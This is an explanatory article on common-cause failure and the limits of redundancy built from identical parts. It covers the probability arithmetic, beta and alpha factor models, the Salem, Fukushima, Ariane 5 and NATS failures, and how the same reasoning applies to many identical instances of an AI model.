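# Common-cause failure and the limits of redundancy built from identical components

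## What redundancy gains and what it assumes

Redundancy means providing more parts than a task needs, so that the system survives if some of them fail. Twin-engined airliners can land on one engine, and hospitals keep generators in case the mains supply stops. The gain can be very large, but only if the parts fail separately. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts, cancels this gain. *BTP 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on digital controls, describes the systems that fail together in this way as "usually identical". Engineers met the problem first in hardware, then in software, and now in AI models, which people run in many identical copies.

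The parallel parts of a redundant system are called channels. A channel can either do the whole job alone or cast one vote on what the system should do. Two pumps feeding the same boiler are channels, and so are three computers that each calculate the same rudder angle.

A fault is a defect in a part or program, and a failure is the event in which that part or program does the wrong thing. A program with a mistyped constant has a fault from the day someone writes it, but it may run for years before an input makes that line run and the program fails. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and active once it does. Many errors never reach the output, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. So a long record without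 failures is weak evidence that a part has no faults, particularly if the record covers only ordinary conditions.

### One working channel, or a majority

Redundant systems differ in how many channels must work. Electropedia's entry *m out of n redundancy* (2015), part of the international electrical vocabulary, gives the general term for systems in which at least m of n items must function. The most important cases here are systems that need one working channel and systems that take a majority vote.

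One working channel is enough if a failed channel stops, or its failure can be detected in some other way, so that another can take over. A NASA design document on spacecraft computers describes paired memories in which the computer reads from one memory until it detects an error, then switches to the other. The pair fails only if both memories fail at the same storage location at the same time. Other spacecraft computers carried unpowered spares, which replaced an active unit after it developed a permanent fault.

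Switching of this sort fails when a channel keeps giving wrong answers that look normal. If two channels disagree, the system can detect that something has failed but not which channel is right. With a third channel, the system can take whatever answer two of the three give. NASA's document calls this arrangement triple modular redundancy, and the engineering course chapter *Probability Tools and Techniques* (2009) describes the two-out-of-three system as "so prevalent" in reactor safety. If any one of a reactor's three sensors could shut the plant down alone, the system would hardly ever miss an emergency, but every false alarm would also stop the plant. Requiring two sensors to agree gives some protection against both missed emergencies and needless shutdowns.

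### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that one channel fails when the system needs it, and take p = 0.01, one failure in a hundred demands.

For any two channels A and B, the probability that both fail is the probability that A fails, multiplied by the probability that B fails given that A has failed:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that two channels both fail is always P(A) × P(B given A), where A and B are the failures of the individual channels. If the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one has occurred does not change the probability of the other, P(B given A) is just P(B). If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is then p², and with three channels it is p³. At p = 0.01, these probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Each added channel makes total failure a hundred times rarer without any improvement to the individual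 parts.

A two-out-of-three voter goes wrong when at least two channels are wrong. There are three ways to pick the pair that fails while the remaining channel works, and each has probability p²(1 − p). All three channels fail with probability p³. The sum is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

which at p = 0.01 comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. Voting therefore makes failure about 34 times rarer than it is for one channel. It does less well than a pair in which either channel is enough, since two failures now defeat three channels, but it copes with channels that give wrong answers without any warning.

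The formula fits outputs that can take only two values, such as "open" and "closed", where two wrong channels must agree. When many answers are possible, two wrong channels may give different answers, leaving the voter with no majority. The calculation counts that as a failure too, although it may be less harmful than a wrong output if the system can stop and call for help.

Larger panels follow the same pattern. Malaiya's university lectures, *Fault Tolerant Computing* (2020), give the general formula, which adds up the probabilities of every combination with enough working channels. If each channel fails with probability p = 0.01, a system that needs a majority of five fails with a probability of about 0.00001. Malaiya states that the formula assumes identical modules "with statistically independent failures".

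Even when that condition holds, voting helps only if the channels are reliable enough. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, pointed out that triplication brings no gain when a module works less than half the time. If each channel fails with probability p = 0.5, the formula gives a system failure probability of 0.5, the same as for a single channel. At p = 0.6 it gives 0.648, which is worse than a single channel.

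The voter can also fail, which further limits the gain from redundancy. If it errs once in a thousand votes, its error probability of 0.001 exceeds the 0.000298 from the channels. Lyons and Vanderkulk dealt with this by triplicating the voters as well.

### What happens without independence

If the channels always fail together, P(B given A) is 1, and the multiplication rule gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for two channels. Adding more channels does not lower this probability. The voter does not help either, because whenever one channel is wrong, the others are wrong too.

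| Arrangement | Probability of failure if channels fail independently | Probability of failure if channels always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, one needed | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Three channels, one needed | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Majority of three | 0.000298 | 0.01 |
| Majority of five | about 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Each channel has the same quality in both columns. The whole gain comes from independence.

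Most real systems fall somewhere between the columns, and even a modest dependence can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose channel B fails one time in ten when A has failed, instead of one time in a hundred. The pair now fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the figure for independent channels. An engineer who tested each channel separately would not detect the dependence, because each still fails once in a hundred demands. It can be detected only from records of how the channels fail together, which are usually sparse because joint failures are rare.

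Voting can even make a system less reliable than a single channel. Suppose three channels fail only in pairs (A with B, A with C, or B with C), each pair with probability 0.005. Each channel belongs to two pairs, so it still fails with probability 0.01. But every failure now affects a majority of the channels, so the vote is wrong with probability 0.015, which is 1.5 times the failure rate of one channel. This case is contrived, but it shows that the error rate of each channel is not enough to determine whether voting will help.

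In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. His method was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produced. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) derived the formula 3p² − 2p³ (in different notation) and listed independent errors among its conditions. Without independence, he gave a much weaker bound, which adds the error probabilities of the three inputs instead of multiplying them. At p = 0.01, this bound allows an error probability of up to 0.03, before counting any error by the voter. He concluded that controlling errors in a long calculation required preserving the favourable conditions, including independence, at every step.

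One of von Neumann's designs carried each message on a large bundle of lines and passed the bundle through layers of three-input voters to correct stray errors. Each voter's output then split into three lines to keep the bundle at its full width. Those three lines carried the same signal, so they were always right or wrong together. If all three had gone into the same voter in the next layer, that voter could not have corrected an error in them. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the lines between layers so that each voter received inputs from different origins.

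Suppose 1% of the lines in a bundle are wrong and the voters are perfect. One layer of voters cuts the error rate to 0.0298%. A second layer cuts it to about 0.00003% if the lines are shuffled first, but otherwise leaves it at 0.0298%, however many voters the layer contains.

Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated how much triplication could improve the reliability of a whole computer, with space and military machines in mind that nobody could repair during operation. Their example was a computer with a 37% chance of finishing its task without failing. Triplicating the entire computer would not have helped, because triplication improves reliability only when each copy works more than half the time. Instead they divided it on paper into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicated each one and put voters between them. The chance of finishing rose to 95%, assuming perfect voters. With voters that work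 99.9% of the time, the same result took 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original amount of equipment. They assumed, among other things, that the modules fail independently. If the three copies of each module had always failed together, the chance of finishing would have stayed at 37% despite the extra equipment.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for many kinds of hardware failure. Two lamps from the same factory seldom burn out in the same minute, because each filament has its own flaws and its own history of heat and vibration. Avižienis and colleagues write that channels that guard against physical faults may share one design "based on the assumption that hardware components fail independently". They call it a lack of failure independence coverage when a system designed for independent failures has joint ones.

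Definitions of redundancy differ on whether it requires independence. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015) defines the term only as "provision of more than one means for performing a function", and a note adds that designers can make the extra means deliberately different to reduce joint failures. *Physical redundancy (glossary)* (2025), from the systems engineering reference SEBoK, requires "two or more independent and identical legs". Under that definition, two channels that fail together are not redundant, so an engineer who has two channels must still show that they are independent. The broader definition is more useful because it leaves independence to be checked separately.

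US reactor rules follow the broader sense. *10 CFR 50 App A* requires a plant's onsite power supplies to have "sufficient independence, redundancy, and testability", which it lists as separate properties. It also requires two "physically independent" circuits from the grid, but allows them to share a right of way, the strip of land that the lines cross, where one storm could damage both. Physical separation removes some shared causes of failure, but statistical independence would require removing all the important ones.

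### Copies of an AI model as channels

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own prompt (the instructions and question it receives) and its own context (everything it has to work from, including the text it has produced so far). Random sampling also differs between instances. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and the software draws one at random, so two instances with the same prompt can give different answers. Once a company has trained a model, running another instance takes only computing time. People often put one question to many instances and take the most common answer, or have one instance write a program and another look for mistakes in it. They also split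 large jobs between instances. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, describes an instance of Claude acting as "an orchestrator of its own subagents" by sending instructions to other instances. The commentary *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* describes short-lived instances that receive one subtask and do not know where it fits in the larger job.

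These arrangements are redundancy in the engineer's sense whenever several instances do the same job or one checks another, and the multiplication rule applies to them unchanged. If one instance gets a kind of task wrong one time in a hundred, the benefit of adding a second depends on how often the second is wrong when the first is. That probability could be close to 0.01 for one sort of mistake and close to 1 for another. An unlucky random draw or a misleading document in one instance's context need not affect an instance that has neither, but a wrong fact absorbed in training is in the weights, which every instance shares. Anyone who relies on a vote or a check among instances therefore needs to know which failures of one instance the others would share.

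## Common-cause failure and how engineers estimate it

Engineers have had to estimate common-cause failure in pumps, valves and generators for about fifty years, above all in nuclear power, where safety depends on redundant equipment that stands idle most of the time. They separate what makes one part fail from what lets the same cause affect the others.

### Root causes and coupling factors

*Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the definition that US nuclear analysts use in their modelling guide, NUREG/CR-5485. In a common-cause failure, two or more items fail from a single shared cause, close enough together to make it uncertain whether the system can do its task. The shared cause has two elements. The root cause is the most basic reason an item failed, which someone would have to correct to prevent the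 failure from recurring. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to the same root cause.

Suppose a calibration procedure contains a wrong number, and a technician follows it on all four of a plant's pressure sensors. The wrong number is the root cause, and the use of one procedure for every sensor is the coupling factor. Correcting the number would prevent the common-cause failure, but so would using a separate procedure for each sensor, because the error would then affect only one. Engineers can break the coupling without knowing the root cause in advance. For example, if different crews maintain two pumps, a mistake nobody anticipated will probably affect only one.

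Rausand remarks in his slides that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, and lists design, hardware, software, function, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location, among others. Identical parts share several of these from manufacture, but parts of different design can still share a room or a repair crew. Analysts group parts that have a lot in common into a "common cause component group" and estimate joint failures within it. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment as typical similarities within such a group.

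How close together failures must be to count as common-cause depends on the system. Rausand gives the example of a room of gas detectors in which the humidity rises. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but they may fail weeks apart. If staff test the detectors once a year, the first could still be out of service when the last one fails, leaving the room unprotected. If staff test weekly, they will probably find and replace the first before the second fails. For safety equipment that stays on standby until needed, Lundteigen and Rausand proposed in 2007 to count failures within the same test interval. For an aircraft, the natural period is one flight.

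The definitions also differ on whether the whole system has to fail. Rausand quotes one from the process industry's standard IEC 61511 that covers only events "leading to system failure", and one from the nuclear industry that has no such condition. Under the process industry's wording, an event that disables two of four pumps in a plant that needs only two does not count as a common-cause failure, so the statistics omit a useful near miss.

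### Similar terms with different meanings

A common-mode failure is one in which several parts fail in the same way, such as two valves that both stick shut. The term does not specify the cause. The valves may stick in the same week for unrelated reasons, and a single cause can make parts fail in different ways, as when a flood short-circuits one pump's motor and blocks another's inlet with mud. Engineers have often used "common mode" and "common cause" interchangeably, particularly in older documents.

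In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes the next. Rausand describes a failed item shifting its load to its neighbours, which fail under it and shift the load again. If two pumps each carry half the flow and one stops, the other may burn out carrying all of it. The remedy is spare capacity, which would not protect the pumps from a flood. A definition that Smith and Watson proposed in 1980, and that Rausand reproduces, therefore restricts common-cause failures to "first-in-line" failures, meaning those not caused by another component's failure.

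A single point of failure is one part that can stop the whole system by itself. Rausand describes two pressure sensors that read the same pipe through one tapping point. If solids plug the tap, neither sensor can detect high pressure, even though both work. The tap is a single point of failure because it has no duplicate. Both sensors could also give wrong readings because someone miscalibrated them, and that failure would not come from any single part.

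Analysts can model a shared cause such as a plugged tap or a loss of power as an event with its own probability, which Rausand calls explicit modelling. Many other shared causes are too numerous or too obscure to model individually, so analysts estimate their combined effect using one or a few numbers.

### Salem, 1983

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up, at 20% power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled for an automatic shutdown. As the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes, the power that held the control rods out of the core ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods and stop the reaction. Neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, and investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed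 the breaker failure. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the manual shutdown.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. An undervoltage attachment released a latch when the protection system cut its current, and a shunt coil opened the breaker when the coil received current. The automatic signal operated only the undervoltage attachments, and the latches in both breakers had jammed. The manual switch worked because it also operated the shunt coils.

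A month later, William Dircks, the NRC's executive director for operations, listed six possible contributors to the failure in *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983): dirt, lack of lubrication, wear, more frequent use than the designers intended, corrosion from improper lubrication, and nicks in the latch surfaces from vibration. These seemed to have combined, with no one main cause. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers, and nobody had done preventive maintenance on them since their installation. The attachments varied more than one might expect of copies. One that the investigators examined had a tight latch spring, and another had a spring so loose that it touched the latch only while latching. Despite these differences, the breakers' shared basic design and lack of maintenance were enough for them to fail together.

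One breaker at Salem's Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982, and one had failed on a real shutdown signal in January 1983. The operating company blamed dirt and corrosion, and that month it had the attachments on all the Unit 1 breakers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted. The corrosion on Dircks's list came from this lubrication. If that corrosion did contribute, a repair meant to protect every breaker helped to disable them together. Both breakers also worked properly on 20 February, two days before they both failed, so a recent success was weak evidence that they would work the next time.

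Salem closely fits the definition of a common-cause failure. It was also a common-mode failure, since the same mechanism jammed in both breakers and kept them closed. It was not a cascade, because neither breaker put extra load on the other. The breakers also had no single point of failure, since either one could have shut down the reactor by opening.

The NRC's remedy was to make the automatic signal operate the shunt coils as well. It required this of all reactors built by Westinghouse, which supplied Salem's, and by Babcock & Wilcox, according to its *Issue 75*. NRC minutes of a 1983 meeting show that one participant, W. Kerr, doubted whether adding a different shutdown device suited the problem, since the NRC's own task force had blamed poor maintenance and management. His doubt was reasonable, because a crew that neglects one device may well neglect two. But a second device that works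 on another principle does protect against a jammed latch, whatever jammed it, and at Salem it had just done so twice. The NRC dealt with the root cause separately, by requiring plants to describe their maintenance programmes for the breakers and to test safety equipment after working on it.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The channels at Salem shared maintenance, while those at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan mainly shared a location a few metres above sea level.

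When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, according to *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The plant lost all outside power, but the emergency diesel generators started and cooling continued. The redundancy worked as designed for about forty minutes, until the tsunami arrived. *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station (NPS) Accident*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives a flood height of 14 to 15 metres on a site about 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled generators, seawater pumps and switchboards, and the reactors that had been running lost their cooling.

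The six reactors had thirteen emergency generators. Ten were water-cooled, stood in basements and depended on seawater pumps at the shoreline. The other three were air-cooled, and one of these, at Unit 6, survived and supplied both Unit 5 and Unit 6. It needed no seawater, it stood in a separate building on higher ground, and its switchgear stayed dry. The other two air-cooled generators, at Units 2 and 4, also stood clear of the water, but they were useless because the flood had reached the basement electrical equipment that carried their power.

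This was a common-cause failure with several modes. The root cause was flooding and the coupling factor was location, but some generators were submerged, some lost their cooling and some lost their connection to the plant. A later TEPCO study considered three ways the flood could have cut the power: an electrical accident on a busbar (a main conductor in the switchgear), a relay that locked the generator out, and a problem in the generator's controls. Parts of the event do not count as common-cause failure under Smith and Watson's definition. A generator that stops because its cooling pump flooded has failed as a consequence of the pump's failure, and analysts would normally model that dependence explicitly.

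The two cases also call for different defences. Better lubrication could have prevented the breaker failures at Salem, but moving the breakers to separate buildings would not have. Fukushima's generators failed because of where they were installed, so buying them from ten manufacturers would not have helped if they had all stayed in the same basements.

### The beta-factor model

To decide how many pumps a plant needs, an engineer has to estimate how likely a shared cause is to make several fail together. Karl Fleming proposed the simplest method in 1975, and Rausand calls it the most commonly used model of common-cause failure. It adds one parameter to the calculation for independent channels.

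Begin with p, the probability that one channel fails when needed, and split it into a part from causes that affect this channel alone and a part from causes that fail every channel:

p = p(alone) + p(shared)

The beta factor, β, is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

β = p(shared) / p

It follows that the shared part is βp and the separate part is (1 − β)p. If one working channel is enough, a system of n channels fails in either of two ways. The shared cause may strike, with probability βp, or all n channels may fail separately, with probability (1 − β)p multiplied by itself n times. Adding the two, and ignoring the very small chance that both happen on the same occasion, gives

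P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, one channel failure in twenty comes from a shared cause. The shared part of p is 0.0005 and the separate part is 0.0095. For two channels, the formula gives 0.0005 + 0.0095² = 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 0.00059.

| Channels, one needed | If all failures are independent | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
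| Three | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| Four | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

The second channel makes failure about 17 times rarer, the third makes it slightly rarer still, and the fourth has almost no effect. With four channels, an engineer who assumed that they fail independently would underestimate the probability of failure by a factor of 50,000.

The figures cannot fall below βp, here 0.0005, because the shared cause disables every channel, however many there are. An extra channel reduces only the second term of the formula, which is negligible by the third channel. Redundancy can therefore improve on a single channel by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 0.05. To do better, the engineer has to make the shared cause rarer or keep it from reaching all the channels. With three channels, halving the separate failures leaves the result at about 0.0005, while halving the shared ones reduces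 it to about 0.00025.

The shared cause sets the same lower limit on the failure probability of majority voting. With these numbers, a two-out-of-three voting system fails with a probability of about 0.00077, of which 0.0005 comes from the shared cause. If the channels were independent, the probability would be 0.000298.

If each channel fails 1% of the time, β = 0.05 means that the second fails about 6% of the time when the first has failed. The NRC's analysis of Salem used more pessimistic figures. It put the failure probability of the first breaker train at 0.0015 and that of the second, once the first had failed, at 0.19. The probability of both failing was therefore about 0.00028, more than a hundred times what it would be if they were independent. Nearly all of that 0.19 must come from shared causes, so it corresponds to a β of almost 0.2, and a third breaker of the same kind would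 have helped very little.

The model is easy to use because it leaves a lot out. It allows a cause to fail only one channel or all of them. Rausand also points out that the definition can lead to an error, which people often forget to correct. Suppose an engineer separates the channels well enough to reduce β from 0.05 to 0.02, but leaves p at 0.01. The separate part then rises from 0.0095 to 0.0098, even though the improvement created no new independent failures. The separate part should stay at 0.0095, and p should fall to about 0.0097. A variant called the C-factor model avoids this error by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that removing shared causes lowers the total.

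### Counting partial failures with alpha factors

Many shared causes take out some of the channels and spare the rest. The alpha-factor model, which dominates US nuclear risk studies together with a related model called Multiple Greek Letter, keeps track of how many. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define it for a group of m redundant parts. If n₁ is the number of failure events that hit exactly one part, n₂ the number that hit exactly two, and so on, then

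αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

In words, αₖ is the probability that a failure event, once it happens, takes out exactly k of the m parts.

Suppose the records for groups of three pumps hold 100 failure events, of which 95 hit one pump, three hit two and two hit all three. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. Two of the 100 events would have defeated a plant that needs only one pump, and five would have defeated a plant that needs two. The beta-factor model can't be used to show that difference because it has no category for events that hit exactly two of the three pumps. An analyst would have to ignore those three events, which is too optimistic if the plant needs two pumps, or count them as total failures, which is too pessimistic if it needs one.

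The alpha factors are shares of failure events, whereas β is a share of one channel's failures, so one cannot simply stand in for the other. The conversion depends on how the plant tests its equipment. For two trains that operators test at staggered times, NRC slides give the probability that both fail as

P(both fail) = (α₁p)² + α₂p

which has the same form as the beta-factor formula, with α₂ in the place of β.

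### What nuclear plants have recorded

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at US plants for the NRC and re-estimates the alpha factors about every five years. Ma and colleagues, mostly from the laboratory and the NRC, discuss values from 2006 to 2020. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107, so roughly one failure event in 93 disables both pumps of a pair. With p = 0.01, the formula for staggered tests gives a probability of about 0.0002 that both pumps fail. That is twice the figure for independent pumps and about a third of that for β = 0.05.

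α₂ varies widely by cause. The laboratory sorts failures into five groups: design (which includes errors in manufacture and installation), environment, human action, faults internal to the component, and other. For the same pumps, α₂ is 0.0347 for environmental causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0152 for design, and it is no higher than the overall average for the other two groups. Coupling would lead us to expect this, because a hot room or a bad procedure usually affects both pumps, while a worn bearing affects only one.

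The estimates also vary by type of equipment. The laboratory's starting estimates, which it then adjusts for each component's own record, are 40–70% below the all-equipment average for pumps and generators and 20–100% above it for valves. Those for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher than the average, possibly because strainers that draw on the same river are exposed to the same weed and silt.

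Common-cause failures have become much rarer:

| Period | Common-cause events per year | Of which complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 32.8 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Of the 405 common-cause events recorded over the whole period, 69, or about one in six, were complete failures, in which every part in the group failed. An engineer who counted every recorded event towards β would therefore greatly overestimate how often a shared cause disables the whole group.

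### Estimating from very few events

Ma and colleagues regard the falling number of events as one of the biggest problems for future estimates. The last line of the table is based on two complete failures in four years. With a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the true average over four years is about 0.2 to 7 failures. A single plant's own records provide even less evidence. If two channels fail together with probability 0.00059 and the operators test the pair every month, they can expect to see one joint failure in about 140 years.

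Analysts therefore borrow evidence from other equipment. Suppose pumps of a similar kind have had 100 failure events, two of them shared, and a plant's pumps have had 20, none of them shared. The plant's record alone gives an estimate of zero, which is not credible after Salem. Combining the two records gives 2 in 120, or about 0.017. The laboratory uses a more careful version of this method, called Bayesian updating, which starts from a distribution based on broad experience, the prior, and shifts it towards the specific record as far as the amount of data justifies. With few events, the result depends heavily on which equipment went into the prior. The laboratory found such large differences between component types that Ma and colleagues now prefer separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else.

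Analysts also use judgement earlier, when they turn an incident report into a count. If one pump failed while its twin was running badly, they have to decide how likely the twin was to fail if called on. They also have to adjust an event from a group of four before using it in an estimate for a group of two. Finally, they have to classify the cause. Salem's breakers suffered from wear, dirt, poor lubrication and the lack of a maintenance procedure, so an analyst could defend classifying the cause as either "component" or "human", which have quite different alpha factors.

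Outside the nuclear industry, engineers seldom have even this much data, and many use a checklist instead. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one with about 40 yes-or-no questions about physical separation, diversity of design, maintenance, staff training, control of temperature and humidity, and similar matters. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. According to Rausand, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the units that process the signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Since redundancy can gain at most a factor of 1/β, the standard in effect caps the benefit of duplicating a sensor at a factor of between 10 and 100, however many copies the designer adds.

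A checklist at least makes engineers look for coupling factors, but its weights are hard to test. Rausand describes a similar scheme from the British nuclear industry, the unified partial method, which calculates β as a weighted sum of scores for eight factors, including separation, safety culture and environmental control. Common-cause failures are too rare for engineers to measure each factor's effect statistically, nobody has established that β varies linearly with the scores, and the factors are not independent. Because of these uncertainties, a β of 3% from such a method is best read as a rough estimate of a few per cent.

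The nuclear industry complains that alpha factors mix all causes together. When the NRC investigates an incident in which one pump failed, it estimates how likely the other was to fail as well. The standard alpha factor used for this is an average over every kind of cause, including those that played no part. In response, the laboratory produced separate alpha factors for each cause, which can raise or lower the estimate. For a pump that failed because of its environment, the figure more than triples. But dividing a small number of events among five causes leaves very few for each, so the laboratory has to pool data from dissimilar equipment. Its cause categories also often don't match the shortcomings that the NRC is investigating. Ma and colleagues consider these uncertainties larger than those of the estimates by component type, and recommend using the component-type estimates for now.

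Some of the errors probably make plants look more dangerous than they are. According to the NRC report on component groups, modelling uncertainties can lead to overestimates. For example, the database covers failures within one reactor unit, but analysts have applied its numbers to generators in two units on the same site, which in most cases probably have less in common. The laboratory plans to collect events by site to check this.

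Fukushima shows that estimates can also be far too low. A β calculated from decades of jammed valves and bad lubrication contains no information about a 14-metre flood, because no such flood is in the data. Analysts have to give a hazard like that its own probability, which they can do only if they think of it and judge its size correctly. Spreading the generators over six reactor units would not have made the estimate safer, since the sea reached nearly all of the generators.

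Nuclear plants are replacing older controls with digital ones, whose redundant channels may run the same program. If they do, a fault in the program is present in every channel from the start. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating experience could be used to estimate failures in such systems.

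## Design faults in identical copies

How quickly a pump wears out depends on its own use and its exposure to dirt and vibration, so a second pump will often still work when the first one stops. But a design fault is in the drawing or the program from the start, so every copy contains it.

Unlike copies of a program, which are exact and do not wear, copies of a machine differ slightly. The breaker attachments that jammed at Salem had different spring tensions, and two pumps with the same weak bracket may crack months apart, which gives the operators time to notice the fault.

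A deterministic program's output depends only on its input and its state, the values it has stored so far. Two copies with the same input and state produce the same output, right or wrong. They always fail together, so the probability that both fail equals the probability that one does. In the beta-factor model, β is 1 for these failures.

Identical copies make design faults easier to remove, since testing one copy tests them all and one correction can fix every copy. But the testers have to think of the input that triggers the fault.

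### The loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and both ran throughout the flight. The main computer used data from one and would switch to the other if the first failed.

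The software in each unit calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. During the flight the value exceeded that limit, and the resulting error stopped the unit.

The backup unit stopped first. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer could not switch to the backup. The active unit then sent diagnostic data about its failure, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned at such a steep angle to the airflow that it broke up.

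Each unit had its own gyroscopes and accelerometers, so their inputs probably differed slightly. The difference did not matter, because both units measured the same flight and any value above the limit would trigger the fault.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The calculation that overflowed helped to align the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because, on Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, as they did once, in 1989. The horizontal bias could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

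The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected the conversions of four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer within its 80% workload target, and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. According to the board, such a test would have exposed the fault.

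The overflow did not have to destroy the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, meaning an error that interrupts the program. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed this rule on a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a processor makes sense when random damage has made it unreliable and a healthy backup can take over. On Flight 501, the rule led to the shutdown of what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

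The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. That would probably have saved the flight, since the error was in a calculation the rocket no longer needed. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they have used the best available methods to show that it is correct, whereas the Ariane programme had assumed the opposite.

### The same flight plan, twice

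A similar failure stopped Britain's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023. The system extracts the part of each route in UK airspace from the flight plans that airlines file. NATS, the air traffic control company that runs it, had a backup on separate hardware with separate power and data feeds. The two systems were also in separate rooms, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the CAA, the British aviation regulator. This arrangement removed several coupling factors, but both systems ran the same software.

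That morning the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL is also the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which came much earlier on the route, and the program confused the two. It therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down as well. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

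Restarting the system did not help, because the plan stayed at the front of the queue and arrived again each time. Automatic processing resumed about six hours after the failure, once the supplier's engineers worked out that staff needed to move the plan to another queue. Until then, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handled at busy times. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people.

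The system had processed over 15 million plans without this failure, but none of them had this combination of features. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier missed the necessary logic when writing the program.

NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The supplier agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the backup from receiving a flight plan that had stopped the primary system. Staff would then have had to handle one flight manually while the backup processed the rest.

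### Software failures that a second copy survives

An identical backup can be of some use against software faults, although these two cases suggest otherwise. The best evidence comes from Tandem Computers, which sold machines for work that could not stop, such as processing transactions. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1985) analysed seven months of failure reports covering more than 2,000 Tandem systems. Duplicating hardware had worked very well. Gray estimated that the systems had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, and that fewer than one in a thousand had led to a double failure or interrupted service.

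Gray guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand faults, yet these faults stopped a system only about once in 50 years of operation. Tandem ran important programs as process pairs, in which a primary process did the work on one processor and sent updates on its state to a backup process on another. If the primary stopped, the backup took over, running the same code with the same faults.

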